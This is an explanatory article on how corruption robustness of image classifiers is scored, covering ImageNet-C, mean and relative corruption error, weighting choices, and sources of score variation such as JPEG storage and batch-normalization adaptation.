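# Measuring a Model's Robustness to Corrupted Inputs: Reliable and Interpretable Scores

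## What a corruption robustness score estimates

Corruption robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when faults such as noise, blur, bad weather or compression degrade its inputs. Unlike an attacker's changes to an input, these faults are not chosen to fool the model. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, but researchers now run similar tests on object detectors, vision-language models (which answer questions about images) and vehicle sensors. A corruption robustness score summarizes the results of such a test in one number, which developers use to rank models and decide which one to deploy.

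Suppose a car's camera software has to distinguish pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and empty road. Its developers keep a test set of 10,000 labelled photographs, all taken on clear days, out of training. If the classifier labels 9,500 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 95% and its clean error is 5%. The developers then use a program to add fog to the same photographs and measure accuracy again. Fog is the corruption type, and its density is the severity, which benchmarks usually grade in three or five levels. The correct labels stay the same, at least until the fog is so thick that no human could give them either. Because each foggy photograph has a clear original, a fall in accuracy comes from the fog and not from harder scenes. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) identify this one-to-one match as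 a difference from other tests on unfamiliar data.

Regulators ask carmakers much the same question. In March 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) stepped up an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, which relies only on cameras to see the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and raises the concern that when glare or airborne obscurants degrade the cameras' view, the software fails to detect the problem or warns the driver too late. In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with severity parameters such as fog density.

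Clean accuracy alone would not be enough to answer such a request. In *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and RegNet have clean accuracies within a tenth of a percentage point of one another. Under one setting of Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel), ConvNeXt stays at 97.8%, while EfficientNet falls to 84.7% and RegNet to 68.4%.

### The definition

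Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the definition that later surveys and benchmarks repeat:

$$\text{corruption robustness of } f \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

In the formula, $x$ is a picture and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of clean data on which the developers trained the classifier $f$. The function $c$ is one corruption, say fog of medium density, and $c(x)$ is the degraded picture. The classifier succeeds when it still gives the right label, $f(c(x)) = y$, and $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability of success over pictures from $\mathcal{D}$. $C$ is the set of corruptions that the classifier might meet. Each has a frequency $\mathbb{P}_C(c)$, meant to approximate how often it occurs in the real world,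 and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the success probabilities, weighted by these frequencies. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) applies the idea to video, includes the real-world distribution explicitly in the formula, and considers the case where training contained none of the test corruptions.

Robustness against an attacker replaces the average with a minimum, $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$. This is the accuracy that remains under the most damaging change $\delta$ that a small budget $b$ allows, chosen for the specific classifier. Fog and sensor noise, by contrast, do not depend on the classifier. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) note in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* that training a model for one kind of robustness brings only limited or selective gains in the other.

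Taken literally, the definition is a forecast of how likely the classifier is to be right about a degraded picture, when such pictures are drawn at the rate they really occur. Almost no published score gives this probability.

### Which corruptions, how strong, and with what weights

What a benchmark can compute is a weighted sum over a finite list,

$$\hat{R} \;=\; \sum_{c}\sum_{s} w_{c,s}\,A_{c,s}, \qquad \sum_{c}\sum_{s} w_{c,s} = 1,$$

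where $A_{c,s}$ is the accuracy on the test set after corruption type $c$ at severity $s$, and $w_{c,s}$ is the weight of that combination. Someone has to decide what goes on the list, how strong each level is and what the weights are. All of these decisions move the score, and none of them is a property of the model.

Studies differ in which corruptions they test. Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 types at five severities. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) added rotation, translation, colour distortion and occlusion, because they often occur in industrial applications and ImageNet-C leaves them out. Convenience probably affects the choice too, since noise takes only a few lines of code to produce and convincing rain takes more work. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep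 Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) examined 53 studies and found that 25 concentrated on sensor faults, such as noise, and only nine on the environment, typically lighting or rain.

Severity 3 fog and severity 3 blur are not comparable unless their strengths are set against a common measure. In *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of detectors that look for objects named in free text, pixelation at severity $s$ shrinks each side of the image by a factor of $2^s$ and then enlarges it again. An image 640 pixels wide therefore keeps the detail of 320 pixels at level 1 and of 20 pixels at level 5. At levels 4 and 5 the detectors risk falling to near-zero accuracy, where the test can no longer distinguish a good detector from a bad one. Laugros and colleagues set the strength of their four added corruptions by how much they reduce the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50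 network, from five percent at the mildest setting to thirty percent at the harshest. For rotation, this gives a range of 8 to 40 degrees. This method makes different corruptions comparable, but only in terms of their effect on that network.

Benchmarks depart furthest from the definition in their weights. The definition weights each corruption type and level by its real frequency, but benchmarks generally weight them all equally. Drenkow and colleagues object that natural conditions differ widely in their frequency and consequences, and that the studies they reviewed often left the true likelihoods unknown or unexamined. Frequencies also vary by place (snow is rare in Egypt or Florida), so no single set of weights could suit every user.

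The weight given to each type of corruption can change which classifier scores higher. Suppose one classifier is right on 90% of dim pictures and 50% of foggy ones, and another is right on 80% and 70%. With equal weights, the second scores higher, 75% to 70%. If 95% of the degraded pictures in deployment are dim and the rest are foggy, weighting by those shares puts the first ahead, 88% to 79.5%.

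Weighting corruption types equally also gives more weight to kinds of problem that several types share. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) treats two corruptions as overlapping when robustness to one tends to come with robustness to the other. It tests this by training two otherwise identical networks, each with one of the corruptions added to its training images, and checking whether training on one corruption also improves robustness to the other. ImageNet-C contains Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which all disturb individual pixels. To the extent that they overlap, an equally weighted score counts robustness to pixel noise three times.

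Equal weights are still defensible because they are simple and, since everyone uses the same ones, nobody can choose them afterwards to favour a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed benchmark partly to prevent shifting criteria and selective reporting. But an equally weighted average estimates accuracy in an unrealistic setting where frost, JPEG compression and frosted glass are all equally common. A sensible compromise is to publish scores weighted for a few typical deployments alongside the usual average, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes for language-model benchmarks. For image corruptions, the easiest version is to publish every $A_{c,s}$ so that developers who know their local weather can do the weighting themselves.

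### Corrupted accuracy, accuracy drop and retention

Once the corruptions and weights are chosen, evaluators must decide how the score should treat clean accuracy. Corrupted accuracy, which some papers call robust accuracy, ignores it and is the share of corrupted inputs that the model gets right. Siedel and colleagues point out that this number combines how good the model is to begin with and how well it withstands corruption, and that subtraction isolates the second. The accuracy drop is therefore clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy, in percentage points. Retention is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Its other names include "robustness score" and "relative robustness". *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models on scientific questions, reports one minus retention as "predictive degradation".

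Here are all three for two invented classifiers in the same fog.

| | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Accuracy drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 76% | 19 points | 0.80 |
| Model B | 80% | 68% | 12 points | 0.85 |

A has the better corrupted accuracy, while B has the better drop and retention. The drop and retention can also rank the models differently. If B's accuracy in fog were only 63%, its drop of 17 points would still be smaller than A's, but its retention would be 0.79, just below A's.

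Although the scores disagree, A is the better choice for someone choosing a classifier for a car. If a share $q$ of the pictures in service is foggy, A gets $95 - 19q$ percent right and B gets $80 - 12q$ percent, so A is more accurate for every $q$ from 0 to 1. B's better drop and retention reflect its lower starting accuracy. Drop and retention are useful for a different purpose, such as working out whether a fog-proofing method does more than improve the model in general.

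The same reversal happens with real models. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small networks on seven sets of medical images, with 50 training examples per class, and tested them under five corruption types at three severities. ABMIL had the highest retention, 0.96, compared with 0.92 for ZACH-ViT. But ZACH-ViT had the best average rank on corrupted performance, 1.57, while ABMIL came third with 3.14. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero attribute this to ABMIL's weaker clean baseline on most of the datasets.

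Among those datasets, OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, is an extreme case. ABMIL's macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages over classes, falls from 0.219 to 0.217 under corruption, a retention of 0.99. ZACH-ViT's falls from 0.304 to 0.255, a retention of 0.84. OCTMNIST has four classes, so blind guessing would score about 0.25. ABMIL is therefore doing no better than a guesser, despite its near-perfect retention. A guesser's retention is always 1, because corrupting the image can't affect answers that don't depend on it.

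*Robust Onion* nevertheless makes retention its key metric, arguing that the ratio is independent of absolute performance and so allows comparison across models and datasets. The ratio does put every model on the same scale, but the study's own results suggest that it is not independent of absolute performance, since relative robustness varies roughly linearly with absolute accuracy across its detectors. This kind of link motivates effective robustness, which counts only the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's clean accuracy predicts.

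### Reliable and interpretable scores

A score is reliable if it is repeatable, is precise enough for the comparison at hand, and holds beyond the corruptions tested. Checking repeatability partly means rerunning the training and the test, because training and many corruptions start from random numbers (in ImageNet-C, each fog cloud is unique to its image). Siedel and colleagues therefore averaged over 20 runs in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and gave 95% confidence intervals. Precision also depends on the size of the test set. If a classifier gets 76% of 1,000 foggy photographs right, the 95% margin of error from the choice of photographs alone is about 2.6 points either way. A rival's score of 77% is then only weak evidence that it is better, although testing both on the same photographs helps. With 50,000 photographs, the margin is under 0.4 points.

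The last part of reliability is the hardest to secure because a developer can train a classifier on exactly the corruptions in the benchmark, and its score will rise whether or not it copes any better with others. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that this leads researchers to overestimate robustness. They discourage the practice, ask anyone who follows it to say so, and supply four extra corruption types for use during development. Of the 53 studies in the review by Drenkow and colleagues, 18 included corruptions in training, and in ten of those the training corruptions appeared to match the ones in the test.

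A score is interpretable if readers know its unit, zero point and reference, and can say what a change of one point means. Corrupted accuracy is easy to interpret. One point is one more correct answer per hundred corrupted pictures, though a useless model scores at the level of guessing (10% with ten equally common classes), not at zero. A point of accuracy drop is a net loss of one correct answer per hundred pictures. The loss is net because the model gets a few pictures wrong when they are clean but right when they are corrupted. Retention is harder to interpret because its reference is the model's own clean accuracy, so a change of 0.01 equals 0.95 points of accuracy for model A and 0.80 for model B. The usual score on ImageNet-C, mean corruption error, uses the errors of an older network, AlexNet, as its reference, so it means little to a reader who does not know how AlexNet performs.

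The distances in NHTSA's letter are easier to use than any of these. A safety engineer can compare the distance at which a car recognises a pedestrian in fog with the distance it needs to stop. To make a similar comparison using a corrupted accuracy of 76%, the engineer would first have to find out how many metres of visibility the benchmark's fog leaves.

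## ImageNet-C, mean corruption error and relative corruption error

The best-known way to score robustness under this definition is to run a classifier on ImageNet-C and report its mean corruption error (mCE). Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which networks do not see in training. This gives 75 test conditions and 3.75 million pictures.

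Three of the types are noise. Gaussian noise imitates a photograph taken in poor light, shot noise arises because light comes in discrete particles, and impulse noise scatters coloured specks like those that bit errors cause. Four types blur the picture as an out-of-focus lens, a frosted window, a moving camera or a rapid zoom would. The weather group has snow, frost on the lens, fog and brightness, and the digital group has contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression. The grouping is a little arbitrary, since contrast counts as digital even though it depends on the light much as brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing".

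The corruptions are supposed to be new to the classifier. People cope easily with distortions they have never seen, such as a new Instagram filter, and the benchmark is meant to test whether networks can too. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), rules out training on any of the 75 conditions. The 2019 version only discourages this, and explicitly allows training with other distortions, such as uniform noise.

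A network can follow this rule and still get most of its improvement from test corruptions that resemble its training data. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) added various kinds of random noise to a network's training images. They then tested it on small photographs with 19 corruption types (the usual 15 and the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for development). None of the training noises was a copy of a test corruption. With one of them, the average error fell from about 71% to 39% on the four noise types in the test, but only from 46% to 44% on the other 15 types.

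### From error rates to mCE

For a corruption type $c$, such as Gaussian noise, the evaluator runs the classifier $f$ on all the photographs at each severity from 1 to 5. Each time, the evaluator records the top-1 error, the share of photographs for which the classifier's highest-ranked label is wrong. This gives five error rates, $E^f_{1,c}$ to $E^f_{5,c}$.

A plain average over all 75 conditions would already be an aggregate score. Hendrycks and Dietterich first adjust for difficulty, because fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. As a yardstick they use AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They add up the classifier's five errors and divide by the sum of AlexNet's five errors on the same corruption, which gives the corruption error (CE):

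$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c \;=\; \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f \;=\; \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c .$$

Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of the photographs with Gaussian noise, and ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, misclassifies about 71%. ResNet-50's CE for Gaussian noise is its error rate divided by AlexNet's. Papers usually multiply this ratio by 100, which gives 80. The mCE is the average of 15 such ratios.

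Adding up the errors across severities before dividing gives each point of error the same weight at every severity within one corruption type. If the division came first, a point at severity 1 would count for more than a point at severity 5 wherever AlexNet makes fewer errors at severity 1.

An mCE of 0 is perfect, and 100 matches AlexNet. The worst possible score, for a classifier that is always wrong, is about 129 because AlexNet gets some of the corrupted photographs right. A lower mCE is better, which is easy to forget when a paper prints it next to accuracies.

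### Relative mCE

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean photographs. To measure the decline itself, Hendrycks and Dietterich add a second score, based on how far the error rises above clean error. They print it, for one corruption type, as

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \left(\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right) \Big/ \left(\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right),$$

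and average over the 15 types to get relative mCE.

Unfortunately, the formula has two readings. If the summation sign covers only the first term, clean error comes off once, from the total of five errors. If it covers both terms, clean error comes off at each severity. The published scores show which reading is right. Under Gaussian noise ResNet-50's error averages 70.9%, against 23.9% on clean photographs, and AlexNet's averages 88.6%, against 43.5%. Subtracting at each severity gives

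$$\frac{70.9-23.9}{88.6-43.5} = 1.04,$$

while subtracting once gives

$$\frac{5\times 70.9-23.9}{5\times 88.6-43.5} = 0.83.$$

The paper's table lists 104, so the paper subtracts clean error at each severity. An evaluator who subtracted it only once, from the summed error, would get a relative mCE of about 80 for ResNet-50 instead of the published 105.0, and would wrongly conclude that ResNet-50 loses much less accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does.

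Later papers, including *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) and the survey by Wang and colleagues, add the missing brackets and write the numerator as $\sum_s (E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}})$. An increase in error equals a drop in accuracy, so relative CE is the classifier's average accuracy drop under one corruption divided by AlexNet's.

### The 2019 results

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested the main image classifiers of the 2010s, all trained on clean ImageNet photographs. A selection shows the pattern.

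| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error nearly halved and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE was slightly higher for ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed" between the two networks, and that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE.

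DenseNet-121 complicates that account because it makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6% against 23.9%), but its mCE is 3.3 points lower. DenseNets and ResNeXts combine features from different parts of the network more heavily than ResNets do, and Hendrycks and Dietterich take their lower mCE as a sign that they represent images better. The larger DenseNet-161 had an even lower mCE of 66.4. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that big networks are more stable on corrupted pictures because of their extra capacity and redundancy.

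"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" also tests repairing images before classifying them. Evening out local contrast lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5, but removing noise raised it to 82.1, probably because denoising also erased fine detail from images that had no noise, and the losses on other corruptions outweighed the gains on noise. A benchmark of only noise corruptions would not have revealed those losses.

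Later changes in training lowered ResNet-50's mCE by as much as 23 points, which equals the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, with almost no change in clean error. The best entry on the ResNet-50 leaderboard in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, a copy of the benchmark's code page, combines DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the training images). It has an mCE of 53.6 and a clean error of 24.2%.

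### ResNet-50's scores as error rates

mCE is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, so a score of 76.7 is easy to mistake for an error rate, especially as many papers print a percent sign after it. Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's average error on that corruption gives the model's actual error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich list AlexNet's errors in an appendix, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) gives them to six decimal places. So does the source code for *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error*, part of OpenMMLab's open-source toolkit for training and testing image classifiers.

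| Corruption type | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's error | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82 | 73% | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | 77% | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75 | 61% | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89 | 74% | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78 | 61% | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80 | 64% | 110 |
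| Snow | 86.7% | 78 | 68% | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75 | 62% | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 54% | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | 61% | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6% | 85 | 55% | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77 | 55% | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7% | 77 | 47% | 132 |

ResNet-50's error rates range from about 32% for brightness to 77% for impulse noise, with a mean of about 61%. The published corruption errors are whole numbers, so each converted rate could be off by up to half a percentage point.

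The conversion also casts some doubt on the claim that robustness barely changed. ResNet-50 classifies 76% of the clean photographs correctly and 39% of the corrupted ones, compared with 56.5% and 21% for AlexNet. Relative mCE is a little above 100 because ResNet-50 loses 37 points of accuracy and AlexNet, which had less to lose, drops 35. But ResNet-50 retains 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet only 37%, so robustness improved a good deal when measured by retention. ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors than AlexNet on each of the 15 corruption types, so a relative mCE above 100 is no reason to prefer the older network.

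Many papers publish only the mCE, without the 15 CE scores it averages. Readers can still estimate the average error rate by multiplying the mCE by a number between 0.77 and 0.79. The result is exact with 0.79 if the classifier has the same CE on every corruption type, and with 0.77 if it has the same error rate on every type.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for a large network trained on unlabeled images, with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet on top. By this rule of thumb, its average error on corrupted images is about 15%. Its clean error is 11.6%, so corruption raises its error by only about four points, compared with 35 for AlexNet. The comparison with the ResNet-50 leaderboard is loose because the network was given larger images than the 224-pixel ones used there. Models with similar clean accuracy can still differ in robustness. In the same tests, SigLIP 2 has a slightly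 lower clean error, 10.9%, but an mCE of 30.0, which means it gets roughly eight more corrupted images in every hundred wrong.

### The weights hidden in the reference model

mCE seems to weight the 15 corruption types equally, since it is a simple average of 15 numbers. But each of these numbers is an error rate divided by something different. If $E^f_c$ is a classifier's error on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities, then

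$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \sum_c \frac{1}{15\,E^{\text{AlexNet}}_c}\,E^f_c ,$$

and the fraction in front of $E^f_c$ is the weight that a point of error on that corruption carries. The fewer errors AlexNet makes on a corruption, the more that corruption counts.

AlexNet's error is 0.565 on brightness and 0.923 on impulse noise. One percentage point of error therefore changes mCE by 0.118 points on brightness and 0.072 points on impulse noise, so brightness counts about 1.6 times as much. The difference is larger for relative mCE, which divides by AlexNet's increase over its clean error of 0.435. That increase is 0.130 on brightness and 0.488 on impulse noise, so a point on brightness counts about 3.8 times as much.

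In a plain average of error rates across the benchmark, brightness, JPEG compression and elastic distortion would together have 20% of the weight. They have 26% in mCE and 37% in relative mCE. The three noise types would also have 20% in a plain average, but have 17% in mCE and 13% in relative mCE. This partly offsets the triple counting of pixel noise, although nobody chose the weights for that purpose. The weights depend on which pictures a network from 2012 had trouble classifying.

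A small divisor can also let one corruption dominate a score. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by 17 points and SqueezeNet's by 39, which gives SqueezeNet a relative CE of 229. That corruption alone accounts for almost half the amount by which SqueezeNet's relative mCE exceeds 100.

The weights can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models, tested only on brightness and impulse noise.

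| | Error on brightness | Error on impulse noise | Plain average | Average after dividing by AlexNet's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.550 | 0.699 |
| Model B | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.540 | 0.709 |

With equal numbers of brightness and impulse noise pictures, B makes fewer errors overall than A. Its error rate is six points higher on brightness but eight points lower on impulse noise. After division, the six points count for more than the eight, so A gets the better score. If both models had a clean error of 0.24, the relative version of the score would make A's lead look large, at 0.81 to 0.96.

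### Is a reference model worth having?

The argument for dividing by AlexNet's error rate is that corruptions differ in difficulty, partly because of the benchmark designer's choices. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose how much to brighten images at severity 5, for example. With a stronger setting, both AlexNet and the classifier under test would probably have made more errors, and the ratio between them would have changed less than either error rate. With a ratio, halving the errors on an easy corruption also counts as much as halving them on a hard one. That is reasonable for measuring general progress, but less so for predicting how many mistakes a system will make, since a misread road sign is equally harmful whether brightness or noise caused the error.

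A fixed reference also helps developers notice when an update makes a model worse overall. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested programs that forecast quantities such as air quality and wind power from faulty sensor readings. They point out that a score which divides a model's error under faults by its own clean error can miss an update that makes both errors worse in proportion. If both errors double, the ratio stays the same, but a score with a fixed outside reference doubles.

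The choice of reference model can change how models rank on mCE. According to the 2019 paper, "any baseline will do", even one that is wrong every time, which makes the score the plain average error. This is fair enough for putting corruptions on a common scale, but not for ranking models. Model A ranks above model B when AlexNet is the reference, but below it when the reference is always wrong. Two models are sure to keep the same order under every reference only if one makes fewer errors than the other on every corruption type, as is the case for ResNet-50 and AlexNet.

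The reference also affects which corruption seems hardest for a model. ResNet-50 has its highest error rate, 77%, on impulse noise. But its highest CE is for glass blur, and its highest relative CE is for elastic distortion, where its 55% error rate is among its lowest. Windmann and colleagues had the same problem when they divided by the errors of a simple forecaster that repeats the most recent values. The worst fault according to the corruption-error scores matched the worst fault according to the model's own increase in error in only a minority of their comparisons. They therefore use such scores to compare models, not to find a model's worst fault. Developers who want to know what to fix should look at the error rates too.

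Benchmarks outside ImageNet need their own reference models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models under 49 corruption types, uses the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each dataset. The reference is Gemma-3-12B (85.3% clean accuracy) on MMBench, a set of questions about images, and Molmo2-8B (31.2%) on the much harder MMMU-Pro. The best mCE is 62.9 on MMBench and 85.0 on MMMU-Pro, but these scores are not directly comparable because each is relative to a different model's errors. If corruption did not hurt the reference models at all, the scores would correspond to about 9 and 58 wrong answers per hundred.

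### One name for several scores

Some papers use the name mCE for a different quantity. Siedel and colleagues (2023) use a 100% error rate as the baseline, so their mCE is the plain average error over 19 corruption types. They report an mCE of 51.33 for a network with ordinary training, which means it gets 51% of the corrupted pictures wrong. On ImageNet-C, with AlexNet as the reference, the same score would mean an average error of about 40%.

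Papers use the abbreviation mrCE for different measures. In *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, it means relative mCE, which subtracts clean error. *PushPull-Net* (2024), a paper on a modified ResNet, uses "mCE" for the average error before dividing by a baseline and "mrCE" for the average ratio to a baseline, without subtracting clean error. Its mrCE is what Hendrycks and Dietterich call mCE, except that the baseline need not be AlexNet, so the two papers' mrCE scores are not comparable.

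The OpenMMLab code can add to the confusion because it returns mCE as a fraction, so ResNet-50's score would appear as 0.767. It also averages over whichever of the 15 corruption types it finds in the data, so testing a model on only brightness and fog still produces a number labelled "mCE", which may look misleadingly good.

Such mistakes are easy to prevent. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error beside mCE, gives the formulas for both, and cites its source for AlexNet's errors. The citation is useful because, as the paper notes, research groups have run ImageNet-C with slightly different processing pipelines.

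## Why the same model can get different scores

The published mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50 comes from one particular way of running ImageNet-C. An evaluator can get a noticeably different score with the same weights by preparing the images differently or changing one software setting. Even with identical preparation, the score has a margin of error because it is based on a limited number of images and only 15 corruption types.

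### Stored files or fresh corruptions

An evaluator can download the corrupted pictures, or run the benchmark's code on the original photographs and pass each result straight to the network ("in memory"). The two sets of pictures differ slightly because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the downloadable ones as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a downloaded picture with Gaussian noise also has some JPEG compression.

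Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, measured the effect on Inception v3, another image classifier, by comparing an ordinary version with one trained on pictures with added Gaussian noise. These are the two versions' accuracies, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption type | Ordinary, in memory | Ordinary, stored | Noise-trained, in memory | Noise-trained, stored |
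|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 36.6% | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 34.3% | 67.5% | 38.8% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 34.7% | 66.4% | 37.7% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 31.1% | 43.4% | 32.9% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 19.3% | 39.4% | 29.8% |

Training with noise raises a network's accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points when the test images are corrupted in memory, but by less than four points when they are loaded from the stored files. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network's accuracy is 57% on the in-memory images and 10% on the stored ones, although people can barely see the difference between the two sets.

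Ford and colleagues attribute the whole gap to compression. That is plausible for noise, which consists largely of the fine detail that JPEG alters. It is less convincing for defocus blur, because the ordinary network loses nine points there even though blurred pictures have little fine detail left. Inception v3 normally takes larger pictures than ResNet-50, so a difference in picture size may also have contributed.

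*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) provides a looser comparison for ResNet-50. Adding noise to a random square of each training picture lowered mCE by 5% on the stored files, from 75.3 to 71.4, and by 13% without the extra compression. But the uncompressed test covered only 12 corruption types and used a different reference model, so compression may not explain all of the difference.

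The stored files are the same for everyone. The benchmark's developers strongly prefer them so that evaluation is "deterministic and consistent", according to its code page, as copied on Ecosyste.ms. Using the stored files also saves a lot of computing. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) corrupted images in memory instead and needed up to six hours on 80 processors for a single corruption type and severity. They warn that the choice between stored and in-memory images can affect results, especially for corruptions that change fine detail.

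Corrupting images in memory better matches a car camera that sends uncompressed frames to the classifier, while using the stored files better matches an app that receives JPEG photographs. Either is acceptable if the paper says which it used. For mCE, AlexNet's errors should be measured on the same version of the images as the model's. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* ensures this by taking both AlexNet's errors and the procedure for creating the data from one earlier paper.

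### Cropping, software and random noise

Evaluators usually resize clean ImageNet photographs to 256 pixels and crop them to the central 224. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, point out that the ImageNet-C pictures are already cropped this way. Repeating these steps enlarges each picture, smooths its noise a little and removes 23% of its area. This mistake is easy to make because the same code can load both sets, and it could raise or lower the score.

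Moving a network between software packages can also change its score. Schneider and colleagues converted three networks from TensorFlow to PyTorch and matched the original resizing method, but all three still lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy. The ResNet-50, for example, fell from 76.3% to 75.6%.

Fresh random noise has less effect on a test set this large. Let $p_i$ be the probability, over random draws of the noise, that the network classifies photograph $i$ correctly, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these probabilities over $n$ photographs. If each photograph gets its own independent draw, the standard deviation that redrawing the noise adds to the accuracy is

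$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}} .$$

For 50,000 photographs and an accuracy of 39%, the upper limit is 0.22 percentage points. The true figure is probably well below that, since many photographs are so easy or so hard that the draw makes no difference. With 1,000 photographs, the limit rises to 1.5 points, and averaging over several draws is worthwhile.

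### Adapting to the test pictures

A much larger change comes from ResNet-50's batch-normalization layers. These layers subtract a mean from each feature and divide the result by a standard deviation, which keeps the values on the scale that later layers were trained on. An ordinary test uses fixed means and standard deviations from the training photographs. Corruption shifts the features, so these fixed values no longer match their actual statistics.

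Schneider and colleagues recomputed these statistics on the corrupted test images, without using labels or changing the learned weights. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%.

They also tried it with fewer pictures. Given $n$ corrupted pictures, they mixed the old and new means,

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}},$$

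and did the same for the variances, where $N$ sets how much the training statistics count. With $N = 16$, even a single corrupted picture, which then has a weight of only 1/17, lowered mCE to 71.4.

The table gives mCE for four versions of ResNet-50. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) introduced ANT, which trains the classifier on noise that a second network has learned to make as harmful as possible.

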